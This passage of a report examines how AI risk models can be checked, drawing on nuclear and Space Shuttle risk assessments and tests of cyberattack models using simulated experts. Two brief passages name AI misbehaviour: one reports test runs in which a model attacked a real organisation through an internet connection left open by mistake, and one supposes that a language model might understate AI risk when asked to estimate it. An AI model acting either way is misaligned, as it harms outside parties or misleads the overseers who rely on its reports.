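An analyst could use this difference to estimate a leak. Suppose an expert gives the hackers a 30% chance overall, a 15% chance through phishing and a 10% chance through a software flaw. If the two methods are independent, together they give 23.5%. A leak of 8.5% makes up the difference:

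$$1 - 0.915 \times 0.85 \times 0.90 \approx 0.30$$

The result depends on the expert having a sound basis for the 30%, such as records of past attacks. For a kind of attack that has never happened, the expert's overall judgement may leave out the same routes as the list.

### The chance that the model is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, approach the problem from outside the model. They observe that a report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the condition that the report's own argument is sound. If $X$ is the catastrophe and $A$ means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

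$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

The original running example gives a 1% chance of at least one harmful event in a year. Suppose the company is 95% confident in the model and thinks the chance would be 50% if the model were wrong. The overall probability is

$$0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.5 = 3.45\%$$

Nearly three-quarters of the overall risk comes from the 5% chance that the model is wrong. The result therefore depends mostly on the assumed 50% chance of harm if the model is wrong, for which the company has little evidence. If that chance were 10%, the overall risk would be 1.45%. If the model were wrong because none of the safeguards worked, the chance of harm would be 86% and the overall risk 5.3%.

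Ord and colleagues looked for evidence on how often arguments fail. In a large medical database, about 6 in 100,000 papers had been formally retracted. But one statistical analysis estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong.

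"Probing the Improbable" divides an argument into theory, model and calculation to find its weak points. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because physicists didn't yet know about radioactive heating, which was a failure of theory. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test knew the relevant physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb was about two to four times as powerful as predicted. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

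In an AI risk assessment, the theory might be wrong about what a novice needs to build a weapon, the model might leave out a route to harm, and the calculation might contain a wrong spreadsheet cell. An analyst can check the spreadsheet in an afternoon, but would need experiments or expert review to examine the theory.

Their main example is the safety of particle accelerators. One analysis put the chance that a collider in New York would destroy the Earth at below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. After the collider had been running for five years, other researchers found a flaw. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been alive to observe its destruction. The corrected estimate was lower, at less than one in a trillion.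 A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the probability of catastrophe given a flawed argument may be small.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who had co-written a safety analysis of a later collider, spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$. This is an extreme example of the kind of figure that the formula makes doubtful, because any realistic chance of a mistake in the analysis is vastly larger.

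An error could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than the estimate. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but argue that when an estimate is extremely low, almost any other value is higher. Their argument is weaker for an estimate of 1%, since there is some room for the true risk to be lower. Still, if a wrong model meant the true risk was equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, the average would be about 5%, because the upward error is much larger.

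The size of the correction also depends on the original estimate. A 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is wrong would raise the company's 1% estimate only to 1.05%. If a report put the risk at one in a billion, the same chance of error would account for almost all of the corrected risk. AI risk models rarely give estimates that low, so the correction matters for them mainly because confidence in the models is low.

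The formula is more useful in reverse, since the company then doesn't have to invent the 50%. In the safety case with ten claims, an assessor who was 95% sure of each was 60% sure of them all. Suppose the company will accept a 2% annual chance of harm and its model gives 1%. The chance of harm if one or more of the claims is false can be at most

$$\frac{0.02 - 0.6 \times 0.01}{0.4} = 3.5\%$$

The company can then ask, for each claim, whether the other safeguards would keep the chance below 3.5% if that claim failed. Ord and colleagues made a similar calculation for the later collider. They used an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths and a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed. To stay within that limit, the chance of destroying the Earth given a flaw had to be below 0.15%.

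A second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces the doubt. If each argument has a 5% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 0.25%, and the 3.45% falls to about 1.1%. Jackson and colleagues similarly recommend using several risk models with different structures. The analyst can be more confident where the models agree, and learns which assumptions matter where they disagree. Weather forecasters already combine models this way, weighting each by its predictive skill.

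Two AI risk models may rely on the same capability tests. If each model has a 5% chance of being flawed, and 2 of those 5 percentage points come from the shared tests, both models are flawed in about 2.1% of cases and the overall probability is 2%. This is the beta-factor model applied to arguments instead of classifiers. Murray and colleagues, who compare independent estimates to check their work, acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

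### Failure types seen only once

Records of past failures can give a more direct estimate of how much the list leaves out. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German codes in the Second World War. If an analyst has $N$ observations, and $N_1$ types appear exactly once among them, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation is of a new type is

$$P(\text{new type}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

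The reasoning is that types seen once were new very recently, so if they are common, there are probably more to come.

Suppose the company's red team has got past all the safeguards 60 times, using 15 types of attack, 6 of which occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate is $6/60$, so about one in ten future successes will be of a type that isn't on the list. If the event tree covers the other nine-tenths, the company should divide its estimate of 0.01 harmful events a year by 0.9, which gives 0.011. The 0.5% leak in the earlier calculation had a much larger effect, making unlisted routes responsible for half of all successes. For Good–Turing to give that result, 30 of the 60 successes would have to be of types seen only once.

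The estimate depends heavily on how the analyst sorts the records into types. Anthropic's searches found seven test runs in which a model attacked a real organisation. Four belonged to one incident and the other three to separate incidents. If each incident is a type, then $N_1/N$ is $3/7$, or 43%. If the type is "the internet connection was open by mistake", all seven runs are of the same type and the estimate is zero. Seven runs are too few for either figure to mean much, but the estimate would still depend on the sorting if there were seven hundred.

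The method also assumes that future failures will come from the same source as past ones. If red-teamers repeat a trick that works, they will find few one-off failures and the estimate will be low, even though real attackers may keep looking for something new. The estimate also doesn't measure how much damage a new type of failure would do. If one in ten successful attacks is of a new type and does a hundred times the usual damage, new types account for over 90% of the expected loss.

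### What a clean record can show

A company might hope to put a limit on all routes together, listed and unlisted, by pointing out that nothing has gone wrong so far. Littlewood and Strigini explained in 1993 why this gives so little support to claims that software is extremely reliable. Suppose a system has run for time $t$ without a failure and the analyst started with no view about the failure rate, treating every value as equally likely. The chance that it will run for a further time $s$ without failing is

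$$\int_0^\infty t e^{-\lambda t}\, e^{-\lambda s}\, d\lambda = \frac{t}{t+s}$$

After three years without a harmful event, the company has only an even chance of three more, on this evidence alone. The event tree suggests a 99% chance of getting through a year without one, but the company would need a 99-year record without harmful events to be that confident from the record alone. Aviation sets a far stricter standard. Murray and colleagues cite the American rule that failures which would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. No manufacturer can test a new design for that long, so most of the evidence has to come from other sources, such as how engineers designed the aircraft and how its parts behave.

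Tests of the safeguards go faster because a red team can make many attempts in a year. To be 95% confident that no more than 0.5% of attempts get through, the company needs 598 attempts in a row that all fail. But if exactly 0.5% got through, the company would have only a 5% chance of passing this test. For a 90% chance of passing, its safeguards would have to let through only about 0.018% of attempts, a rate about 28 times lower.

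Most companies know something about their safeguards before testing, and conservative Bayesian inference lets them use that knowledge without overstating it. The assessor makes one limited claim, such as 90% confidence that the combined failure probability of the safeguards is at most 0.005. The analyst then uses the set of beliefs that gives the worst result among all those that fit the claim.

Before any tests, the worst case is that the remaining 10% of the probability falls on safeguards that never work. The average failure probability is then $0.9 \times 0.005 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.1045$, and the estimate of harm is 0.21 events a year. Suppose testers try to get past the safeguards 60 times and fail every time. That rules out safeguards that never work, so the worst case is now that the 10% falls on safeguards with a failure probability of about 0.022, which would pass such a test a quarter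 of the time. The average failure probability drops to 0.0056 and the estimate of harm to 0.011 events a year.

More tests can't bring the average below 0.005, because the assessor never claimed anything more precise. The result also depends heavily on the original claim. If the assessor had been only 50% confident, the same 60 tests would give 0.019 events a year. The method prevents the analyst from adding unjustified detail to a belief, but it can't show that the belief was reasonable.

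These calculations apply only to the kinds of attempt tested. If the red-teamers work only through the chat window, their 598 failed attempts provide no evidence about stolen models or bribed employees. To put an upper limit on the risk from unlisted routes, the company would have to let the red team choose its own way in, including through suppliers and staff. Even then, the limit would apply only to routes the red-teamers could think of and were allowed to use.

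### An arbitrary number or zero

Critics can fairly object that allowances for the unknown are arbitrary. In the table of leaks, the estimate for the existing classifier ranges from 0.01 to 0.11 harmful events a year, depending on a number that nobody has measured. An analyst could choose 5% to justify blocking a product or 0.05% to justify launching it. A large allowance can also hide real improvements, because the total would hardly change even if a company cut its listed risk tenfold.

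The reply is that leaving the term out also amounts to choosing a value, zero, which is harder to defend. A leak of zero means that the list of routes is certainly complete, which Murray and colleagues expressly don't claim. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the more general argument by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials to draw on. The probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and have to come from experts' qualitative judgements. The paper argues that there is no alternative to using such estimates when doing nothing is just one of the options.

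Another worry is that allowing for the unknown could rule out almost anything, because nobody can prove that a harmless act won't lead to disaster. Ord and colleagues consider someone who drops a pencil. Because there is no plausible way for the pencil to destroy the world, dropping it is no more likely to do so than holding on to it, and the two risks cancel. An AI model that helps people plan attacks, however, could plausibly cause harm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

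An analyst who accepts the reply must still avoid counting the same omission twice. A 1% shared cause and a 0.5% leak together raise the running example to 0.04 harmful events a year, or a 3.9% annual chance of harm. Adding a 5% chance that the model is wrong, and a 50% chance of harm if it is, raises the result to 6.2%. But a missing route is one of the main ways the model could be wrong, so the leak may already account for part of that last increase.

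The company can work out how large the leak would have to be to change its decision, instead of choosing a value for it. If its limit is 0.02 harmful events a year and the listed routes give 0.01, it can tolerate a leak of up to 0.5%. Whoever approves the launch then has to judge whether fewer than one attempt in 200 would get through by an unlisted route.

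## How older risk models compared with what happened

Supporters of AI risk models often point to older industries. Touzet and colleagues write that industries such as nuclear power and aviation achieved "dramatic safety gains" by making risk management routine, and they partly credit risk modelling. Modelling could have helped even if its numbers were wrong, since an engineer who draws a fault tree may find a weak valve whatever probability they assign to its failure. Checking the numbers requires estimates published before the accidents, which exist for both nuclear power and the Space Shuttle.

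### One core melt in 20,000 reactor-years

The first official estimate of the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident came from a poll of experts. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a 1957 report estimated that a sudden loss of cooling water could kill 3,400 people if the emergency cooling and the containment building also failed. The experts put the chance at around one in a million per reactor per year. The Atomic Energy Commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact number.

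The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) replaced the poll with event trees and fault trees. Sixty people, under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent three years and about \$4 million on it. They traced thousands of possible accident paths and added up the probabilities of those in which the reactor's fuel melted. The total was one core melt per 20,000 years of operating a single reactor. For the 100 reactors the United States expected to have by about 1980, that meant a one-in-200 chance of a core melt each year.

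Such a figure could not have come from operating experience alone. American reactors of this kind had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel, which rules out only melting rates above roughly 1 in 67 per reactor-year.

The study predicted that most core melts would kill nobody. Its worst case, with 3,300 deaths, had a probability of about one in a billion per reactor per year. The 1957 experts had given a probability a thousand times higher for an accident of almost the same size. No operating record will be long enough to show which estimate was closer.

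Rasmussen's team estimated that its probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of five. The team conceded that it could not prove its list of accidents was complete, but thought it "unlikely" that it had overlooked one that would significantly change the overall risk.

### The regulator's partial withdrawal

Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group reported in September 1978 that it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that the error ranges were "greatly understated". It blamed thin data, questionable statistics and the analysts' inability to quantify common-cause failures. It also thought the study's summary played down the uncertainty and made reactors look safer than the analysis justified.

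The same reviewers considered event trees and fault trees the best available tools where the data were adequate, and they credited the study with working out the sequence of events in many possible accidents.

In January 1979 the NRC accepted these findings. It withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the study's overall risk estimate reliable. Staff could still use individual parts of the study where the data supported them, and the NRC favoured wider use of the technique.

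NRC staff had meanwhile searched their files for decisions that relied on the study. They found many mentions but only three cases that needed another look. In one, staff had used the study's disputed estimate of the overall core-melt probability as a benchmark when proposing a limit on how often reactors might fail to shut down.

### Three Mile Island

Two months after the NRC's statement, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators cut it back because they believed the reactor had too much water, and about half the core melted.

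The accident revived the study's reputation. According to a later NRC history, the study had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Its prediction about deaths also held, since the accident killed nobody directly.

However, the study did not foresee why the operators would make mistakes. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, point out that the study's estimate for the loss of emergency cooling left out the possibility of inadequate instruments in the control room. They consider these instruments the main reason the accident progressed to a core melt.

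The failed assumption was that a working safeguard would keep running. An AI company would have the same problem if an engineer misread a dashboard during an attack and turned off a safety classifier. Random audits would miss this because the classifier would be most likely to be turned off while an attacker was testing it.

One accident is limited evidence about the estimated frequency. If between 50 and 100 American reactors were running in the three and a half years after the study, its figure implied a 1% to 2% chance of a core melt in that time. An analyst should trust the estimate less after such an event, but the event could have happened even if the estimate was correct.

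### How to count core melts

A larger number of accidents would test the estimate better, if people can agree on which ones to count. Benjamin and colleagues count three core-melt accidents worldwide, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years. That is one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the rate the study estimated. The table includes some alternative counts.

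| What the analyst counts | Number | One per how many reactor-years | Multiple of the 1975 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | 5,000 | 4 |
| Reactors whose cores melted | 5 | 3,000 | 6.7 |
| Accidents, leaving out Chernobyl | 2 | 7,500 | 2.7 |
| Accidents in the first 4,000 reactor-years | 2 | 2,000 | 10 |
| Accidents from risks already known | 1 | 15,000 | 1.3 |

Three cores melted at Fukushima in 2011, which explains the second row. One tsunami had flooded the emergency power supplies, so the three failures were not independent. A model that treated those supplies as independent would have missed this common cause. Counting all three meltdowns gives the right number of wrecked reactors but overstates how often accidents begin.

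Chernobyl is also a doubtful test, because the American study covered only the two types of water-cooled reactor used in the United States, and Chernobyl's was neither. The third row leaves out the accident but still counts the running time of similar Soviet reactors, so the true multiple would be slightly higher.

Benjamin and colleagues use the fourth row to argue that the risk in the 1970s may have been ten times the estimate. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years. But an accident rate calculated over a period cut off soon after an accident will usually be too high.

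In the last row, only Fukushima counts as a known risk. Chernobyl's operators had blocked automatic safety systems to carry out a test, and existing risk analyses didn't cover people actively doing the wrong thing. By this classification, the study was nearly right about the accidents it had modelled, but two of the three that happened were outside the model. The missing routes, which a leak term is supposed to cover, would then have carried twice the risk of the listed ones.

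Even that classification is open to dispute. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that some people regard Fukushima as an underappreciated risk too, and that a single accident could be bad luck.

With so few accidents, chance also matters. At the study's rate, 15,000 reactor-years should have produced 0.75 core-melt accidents. The probability of three or more would be 4%, and of two or more 17%, so the case against the estimate depends heavily on whether Chernobyl counts. With three accidents, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700 reactor-years. The study's estimate was probably several times too low. Its stated uncertainty of a factor of five just about covers the error, although the reviewers had good reasons to call that range too narrow.

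The study also warned against applying its figure to the reactors of 2000, because later designs would probably be safer. If they were, the worldwide average makes the original estimate look more accurate than it was for the reactors it described.

### Learning from near misses

The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which followed the Lewis review, studies events in which some of the steps leading to a core melt have happened. This lets the regulator learn faster than it would by waiting for core melts. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes the basic calculation. If plant staff discover that an emergency pump has been broken for six months, analysts set the pump's chance of working to zero and recalculate the risk for that period.

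The result is the chance that the core would have melted, given what had already failed. The programme counts an event as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in a thousand.

The company in the running example could do the same. If it found that its classifier had been off for ten days, the chance of a harmful event during those days would have been about 0.5%, compared with the usual 0.03%. Three such discoveries in a year would add about 0.016 expected harmful events, which is more than the event tree's estimate for the whole year, even though no harm had occurred.

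Precursors can also test part of a risk model quickly. The event tree implies that 5 attempts a year get past screening and the classifier and reach monitoring. If the tree were right, the chance of finding 15 or more in a year would be less than 1 in 1,000, so a company that found 15 would know within a year that a figure for one of the early steps was wrong. Waiting for harmful events, which the tree predicts once a century, would take far longer. The last step, from an assisted attempt to harm, would remain untested.

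The method also has to take the rest of the path to disaster from the existing risk model. If that model lacks a route to disaster, analysts may give a near miss on that route a low score or none. People can even take the near miss as reassurance. Before the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, the O-rings that sealed the booster rockets' joints had a long history of erosion, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*. The original design had not allowed for any erosion, but managers still launched in record cold.

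### From 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 12

The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and NASA lost the crews of *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*. The table compares those two losses with the number that various estimates of the risk per flight would imply for the whole programme.

| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Managers in the early years | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
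| Engineers in the early years | 1 in 100 | 1.4 |
| J. H. Wiggins Co., 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| R. K. Weatherwax, 1983 | 1 in 35 | 3.9 |
| NASA, 1995 | 1 in 131 | 1.0 |
| NASA, 1998 | 1 in 234 | 0.6 |
| NASA's full models, 2003 to 2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | 1.5 to 2.2 |

The first two rows come from a news report copied on collectSPACE, a site for space enthusiasts, and the rest come from Benjamin and colleagues. In the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, NASA's shuttle director said the agency's figure before *Challenger* was 1 in 10,000.

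The official early figures were too low by a factor of at least a hundred. They came from judgement rather than a full risk model, and according to IEEE Spectrum, NASA preferred careful design to quantitative risk analysis. The worst numbers in the table are therefore evidence of managers' overconfidence more than of flaws in event trees. Weatherwax took the Wiggins approach but used more data on past failures. His estimate implied about twice as many losses as occurred, which is a good result for 1983.

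NASA's later models did less well before the *Columbia* accident than after it. The 1998 analysis had "no integration of elements", meaning it didn't combine the Shuttle's major parts into one system. Five years later, insulating foam from the external tank broke *Columbia*'s wing, so one part caused another to fail.

In *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, Hamlin, Canga and colleagues calculated a 1 in 85 risk of losing the shuttle on each flight, with a range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123. They wrote that the estimate "highly agrees with flight history", which was two losses in the first 129 flights, or 1 in 65. This agreement is weak validation because the modellers knew how both shuttles had been lost and had added those causes to the model. The estimate was also for a vehicle that NASA had made safer since those losses.

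Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, made better use of this hindsight by applying the model to earlier versions of the vehicle. The calculated risk for the first flight was 1 in 12. Risk hardly changed over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and then fell in steps after the accidents. It also rose at times, because of outside events and because NASA gave up some safety margin for better performance. In one case, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam to comply with a workplace safety directive. More debris then hit the Shuttle, and the calculated risk rose by about 80%.

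The 1 in 12 estimate also comes from a model and could be too high. NASA completed 24 flights before losing a shuttle, and if the risk was 1 in 12 per flight, the chance of that was only 12%. Either NASA was lucky, or analysts who had seen two disasters gave the causes of those disasters slightly too much weight.

Benjamin and colleagues then removed the lessons of the two accidents from the model and concluded that the real risk before *Challenger* was about five times what a detailed analysis would have given at the time. Engineers already knew that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the vehicle, but a run of successful flights had made people overconfident, and NASA had not properly checked its model of foam damage over the full range of flight conditions. Both scenarios were already listed, but with probabilities that were far too small, so a complete list of scenarios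 would not have prevented the error.

### People and first flights

Older risk models also tended to cover hardware failures more thoroughly than human causes of failure. *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, by Williams, Ross and Nieberding, attributes much of the optimism in the Shuttle studies to their omission of human causes. Human causes dominated in the paper's collection of more than fifty failures of rockets, spacecraft and related systems.

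In one case, a Titan rocket tumbled in 1999 because someone had entered an exponent in its software as zero instead of one. The people checking the software didn't understand it well enough to notice. The testers ran it with default values instead of the flight values. Staff at the launch site saw something unusual but didn't follow it up properly. Each check failed for an ordinary reason, but a fault tree that joined the three with an AND gate would have made the accident look very unlikely.

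Their own method scores a programme on such human causes. It gave a 4.5% chance of failure for a type of Titan rocket that had already been retired, and the actual failure rate was 6.7%. They call the agreement reasonable, but the scores for individual causes differed considerably from what had gone wrong. Errors in the parts can cancel out and leave the total roughly right, so an analyst who compared only the totals would miss them.

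Another recurring mistake is to model a new system as if it were an old one. Cross and Vesely report in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new rockets have failed far more often in early flights than risk models predicted, because the models typically describe a mature vehicle. Benjamin and colleagues report that across 19 launch systems, 28% of the first few launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches.

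They propose adding a margin for risks that analysts have missed or underrated. The margin is about four times the calculated risk for a new system built with unfamiliar technology under significant time pressure, where cost or schedule matters at least as much as safety. Under extreme time pressure, it can reach nine times. The company in the running example would report 0.05 harmful events a year with the first margin, or 0.1 with the second, instead of 0.01.

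A developer can drop the margin only after at least 125 flights or equivalent runs of the same system, with evidence that the risk has levelled off. It isn't clear what would count as a flight for an AI model, but a company that replaces its model every few months may never get past the early period. The multiples are rough. Most of the data come from space flight, and Benjamin and colleagues used the same few programmes to derive the categories and to justify them.

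### Different teams, different answers

Two groups assessed the Space Shuttle's risk, one in 1982 and the other in 1983, and their estimates differed by a factor of between about 30 and 300. Two competent teams should get similar results if a risk estimate depends mainly on the system being assessed.

In the European ASSURANCE project, which finished in 2001, seven teams analysed the same ammonia storage plant to compare their results. For some of the same accidental releases, their estimated frequencies differed by several powers of ten. The teams had defined the accidents differently and taken failure rates from different sources. They were assessing physical equipment that could be inspected, so teams assessing how strangers might misuse a chatbot would presumably agree even less.

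An international study tested human reliability methods by comparing analysts' predictions of how control-room crews would perform in difficult scenarios with what crews had done in a simulator at Halden in Norway. Estimates for the same task often differed widely. Some analysts had not recognised what would make a scenario hard, such as misleading instrument readings that led the crew to the wrong procedure. In a follow-up in the United States, several teams used the same method and their results still varied, so the choice of method was only part of the problem.

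One team's error range doesn't show how much another team's estimate might differ. The Monte Carlo simulation in the running example produced a range of 0.0015 to 0.067 harmful events a year, but a second team might draw a different tree and get a range that hardly overlaps the first.

### Rankings and totals

Risk models may still show which weaknesses matter most. Hamlin and colleagues compared two versions of the Shuttle model that provide some evidence for this. The same five scenarios ranked highest in both, including debris strikes, main engine failure and crew error during landing. Only one of the next five in the newer version had been in the older version's top ten. One of the other four moved up because NASA had found its earlier probabilities unsubstantiated and replaced them. The top five made up about two-thirds of the total risk, so a manager who concentrated on them would have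 made the same choices with either version.

But these two versions came from one programme, and both were written after the accidents. Before *Challenger*, a ranking would have put booster failure and debris much too low. The Reactor Safety Study did better by drawing attention to small leaks and operator error before Three Mile Island, although its model did not cover the confusing instruments that turned a leak into a meltdown. The record therefore moderately supports rankings among failures that the analysts have understood, but it does not support assuming that the largest risk is on the list or that a scenario near the bottom belongs there.

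Absolute frequencies have a weaker record. The best estimates, which used failure data for each step, came within a factor of ten of the observed frequencies, and most of the errors were underestimates. The official Shuttle figures were wrong by far more. Estimates for accidents much rarer than a core melt remain untested. This suggests that if an AI company estimates 0.01 harmful events a year, the true figure could easily be 0.1. Even that margin assumes inputs as good as the nuclear industry's were, which most AI models don't have.

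The older industries don't rely on calculated risk totals alone. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission combines calculated probabilities with engineering judgement. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they surveyed use both probabilistic assessment and fixed requirements that a system must meet however unlikely the accident. An AI company following that practice might require its classifier to be running before the model answers anyone, even if an event tree put the risk at one harmful event a century.

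## How AI risk models have been tested

AI risk models have no record of accidents to be tested against, whereas nuclear analysts could compare the Reactor Safety Study with a handful of core melts and NASA's analysts had two lost shuttles. Jackson and colleagues write that the catastrophes these models describe have not happened and that good records of near misses are scarce. Researchers have therefore relied mostly on weaker tests. They check whether a model's estimates are consistent with each other, ask experts whether the numbers look right, or compare a single step of the model with experimental results. They have rarely compared a forecast with what later happened, and never for the losses the models are meant to predict.

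Many of the published tests concern cyberattack models from SaferAI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine of these models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They asked nine cybersecurity specialists how each input to one model, such as the number of attackers, would change if an AI could solve a given hacking task. That model covers ransomware attacks against small companies. For all nine cyberattack models, the researchers also used simulated experts, which are language models instructed to answer as particular kinds of specialist.

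### Estimates that agree with each other

Cybench and BountyBench test hacking ability. Cybench has 40 competition exercises, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. If both measure the same skill, an estimate based on an AI's Cybench score should be close to one based on its BountyBench score. Murray and colleagues compared such estimates from their simulated experts, and each pair differed by at most 3.6 percentage points, or 5.73% in relative terms.

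A 5.73% difference is small for a single input, but a risk model multiplies many inputs together. If one benchmark gave a figure that much higher for each of ten inputs, the final estimate would be 75% higher.

Quarks and others at SaferAI checked whether simulated experts' answers moved in the right direction. According to Murray and colleagues' summary, the simulated experts estimated more uplift when the AI could solve harder tasks, and their answers changed sensibly when the researchers altered the attacker's skill or the target's defences.

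For some inputs to the cyberattack models, simulated experts estimated less uplift from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though the prompt said it could also solve all the easier ones. Human experts mostly avoided this mistake, perhaps because they saw all the tasks side by side. But one of them gave the same answer for every task, and another's estimate with AI was a third of their estimate without it.

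Murray and colleagues also checked how well the human experts judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has a reason to give a wider range. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group and the width of their range averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. The Monte Carlo simulation uses these ranges, so an overconfident expert makes the final estimate look more certain than it should.

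None of these checks can show that a predicted loss is right. If the modellers had entered every damage figure ten times too high, the predicted losses would be ten times too high, but the two benchmarks would still give matching estimates and harder tasks would still give more uplift.

Cybench and BountyBench could also be measuring the wrong thing. In the online discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's researchers acknowledged that some experts considered a benchmark task irrelevant to the attack step they had to estimate. For example, neither benchmark tests social engineering, so the experts had to guess how well an AI that is skilled at hacking would deceive people. A critic in the same discussion suspected that asking experts directly about the outcome would work better than building a model.

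### One reviewer and three false numbers

An expert reviewer can catch errors that a consistency check would miss, but only if the reviewer reads the numbers critically. Murray and colleagues tested whether one of their cybersecurity reviewers did so. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three.

Picking three of the twelve numbers at random would give a 1 in 220 chance of finding exactly the false ones, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the trial had only one reviewer and three false numbers, and a reviewer who catches just 37% of such errors would still catch all three about 5% of the time. Larger errors are also easier to spot: a probability of 0.9 that should be 0.1 stands out much more than a 0.9 that should be 0.6.

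The trial is good evidence that this reviewer was paying attention and knew the subject. It can't reveal an error that he shared with the modellers. If everyone in the field believes that few criminals would bother to attack small hospitals, a reviewer from the field will approve a low estimate whether or not the belief is true.

### Simulated experts and human ones

Another form of expert review compares estimates from a panel of human experts with those from a panel of simulated experts. On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower, by up to 70%.

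Disagreements about quantities compound because the model multiplies the quantities together. If the simulated experts' estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack were each 70% lower than the human experts' estimates, the total would be $0.3^3 = 0.027$ of the human figure, even with identical probabilities of success. The human experts' estimates of how much AI would increase the total risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated ones. Murray and colleagues used simulated experts for the other eight models and accept that those results may be too low.

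Lorenz and Fritz (2026) examined simulated panels more closely in *Scalable Delphi*. Their work isn't fully independent, because Fritz also co-authored the cyberattack models. They gave five simulated specialists the same briefing as a human panel, had another language model summarise the specialists' arguments anonymously, and then asked for revised answers.

Researchers first repeated an earlier SaferAI study, in which two human panels had estimated how likely an attacker with AI was to develop working malware. The two panels' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. A panel simulated with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 differed from the more pessimistic human panel by only 5.0 points, while a panel simulated with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 differed from it by 12.8. Agreement with one human panel is weak evidence of accuracy when the other disagrees this much. If the more optimistic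 panel was right, GPT-5.1's estimates were off by 12 to 22 points.

The comparison was more useful for finding a badly worded question. In the ransomware study, simulated experts gave ransom figures below the level without AI, which made no sense. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of \$550,000. The question was about the average payment, but four of the five simulated experts on each panel had started from the average over all victims:

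$$0.3 \times \$550{,}000 = \$165{,}000$$

After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. The same misreading may have affected the original study. It makes an answer 70% too low, which matches the largest gap Murray and colleagues found, and it could also explain why one human expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline. An ambiguous question about damage would cause a threefold error in the final estimate, and agreement among panel members would not reveal the error if they had all misread the question.

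Close agreement within a simulated panel is poor evidence for another reason. Discussion reduced the average difference between specialists simulated with the same language model from 2.4 points to 0.5. When different language models simulated the same specialist, the difference fell only from 4.8 points to 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty from the first round, before the discussion, and from several language models.

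Jackson and colleagues conclude that simulated experts' estimates are coherent and plausible in direction, but that nobody has shown them to be accurate in absolute terms. They also note that the method is circular, because the simulated experts are the same kind of system as those whose risk they estimate. A language model that could recognise that it was being asked to estimate this risk might even have an incentive to understate it.

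### Predicting scores that researchers can check

Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated experts by asking them to estimate AI systems' scores on hacking benchmarks, which are inputs to a risk model. They hid one system's score, showed the panel the others, and asked for an estimate. They used benchmark scores because these are published, so the estimates could be checked, while nobody can look up the true chance that a ransomware attack will succeed.

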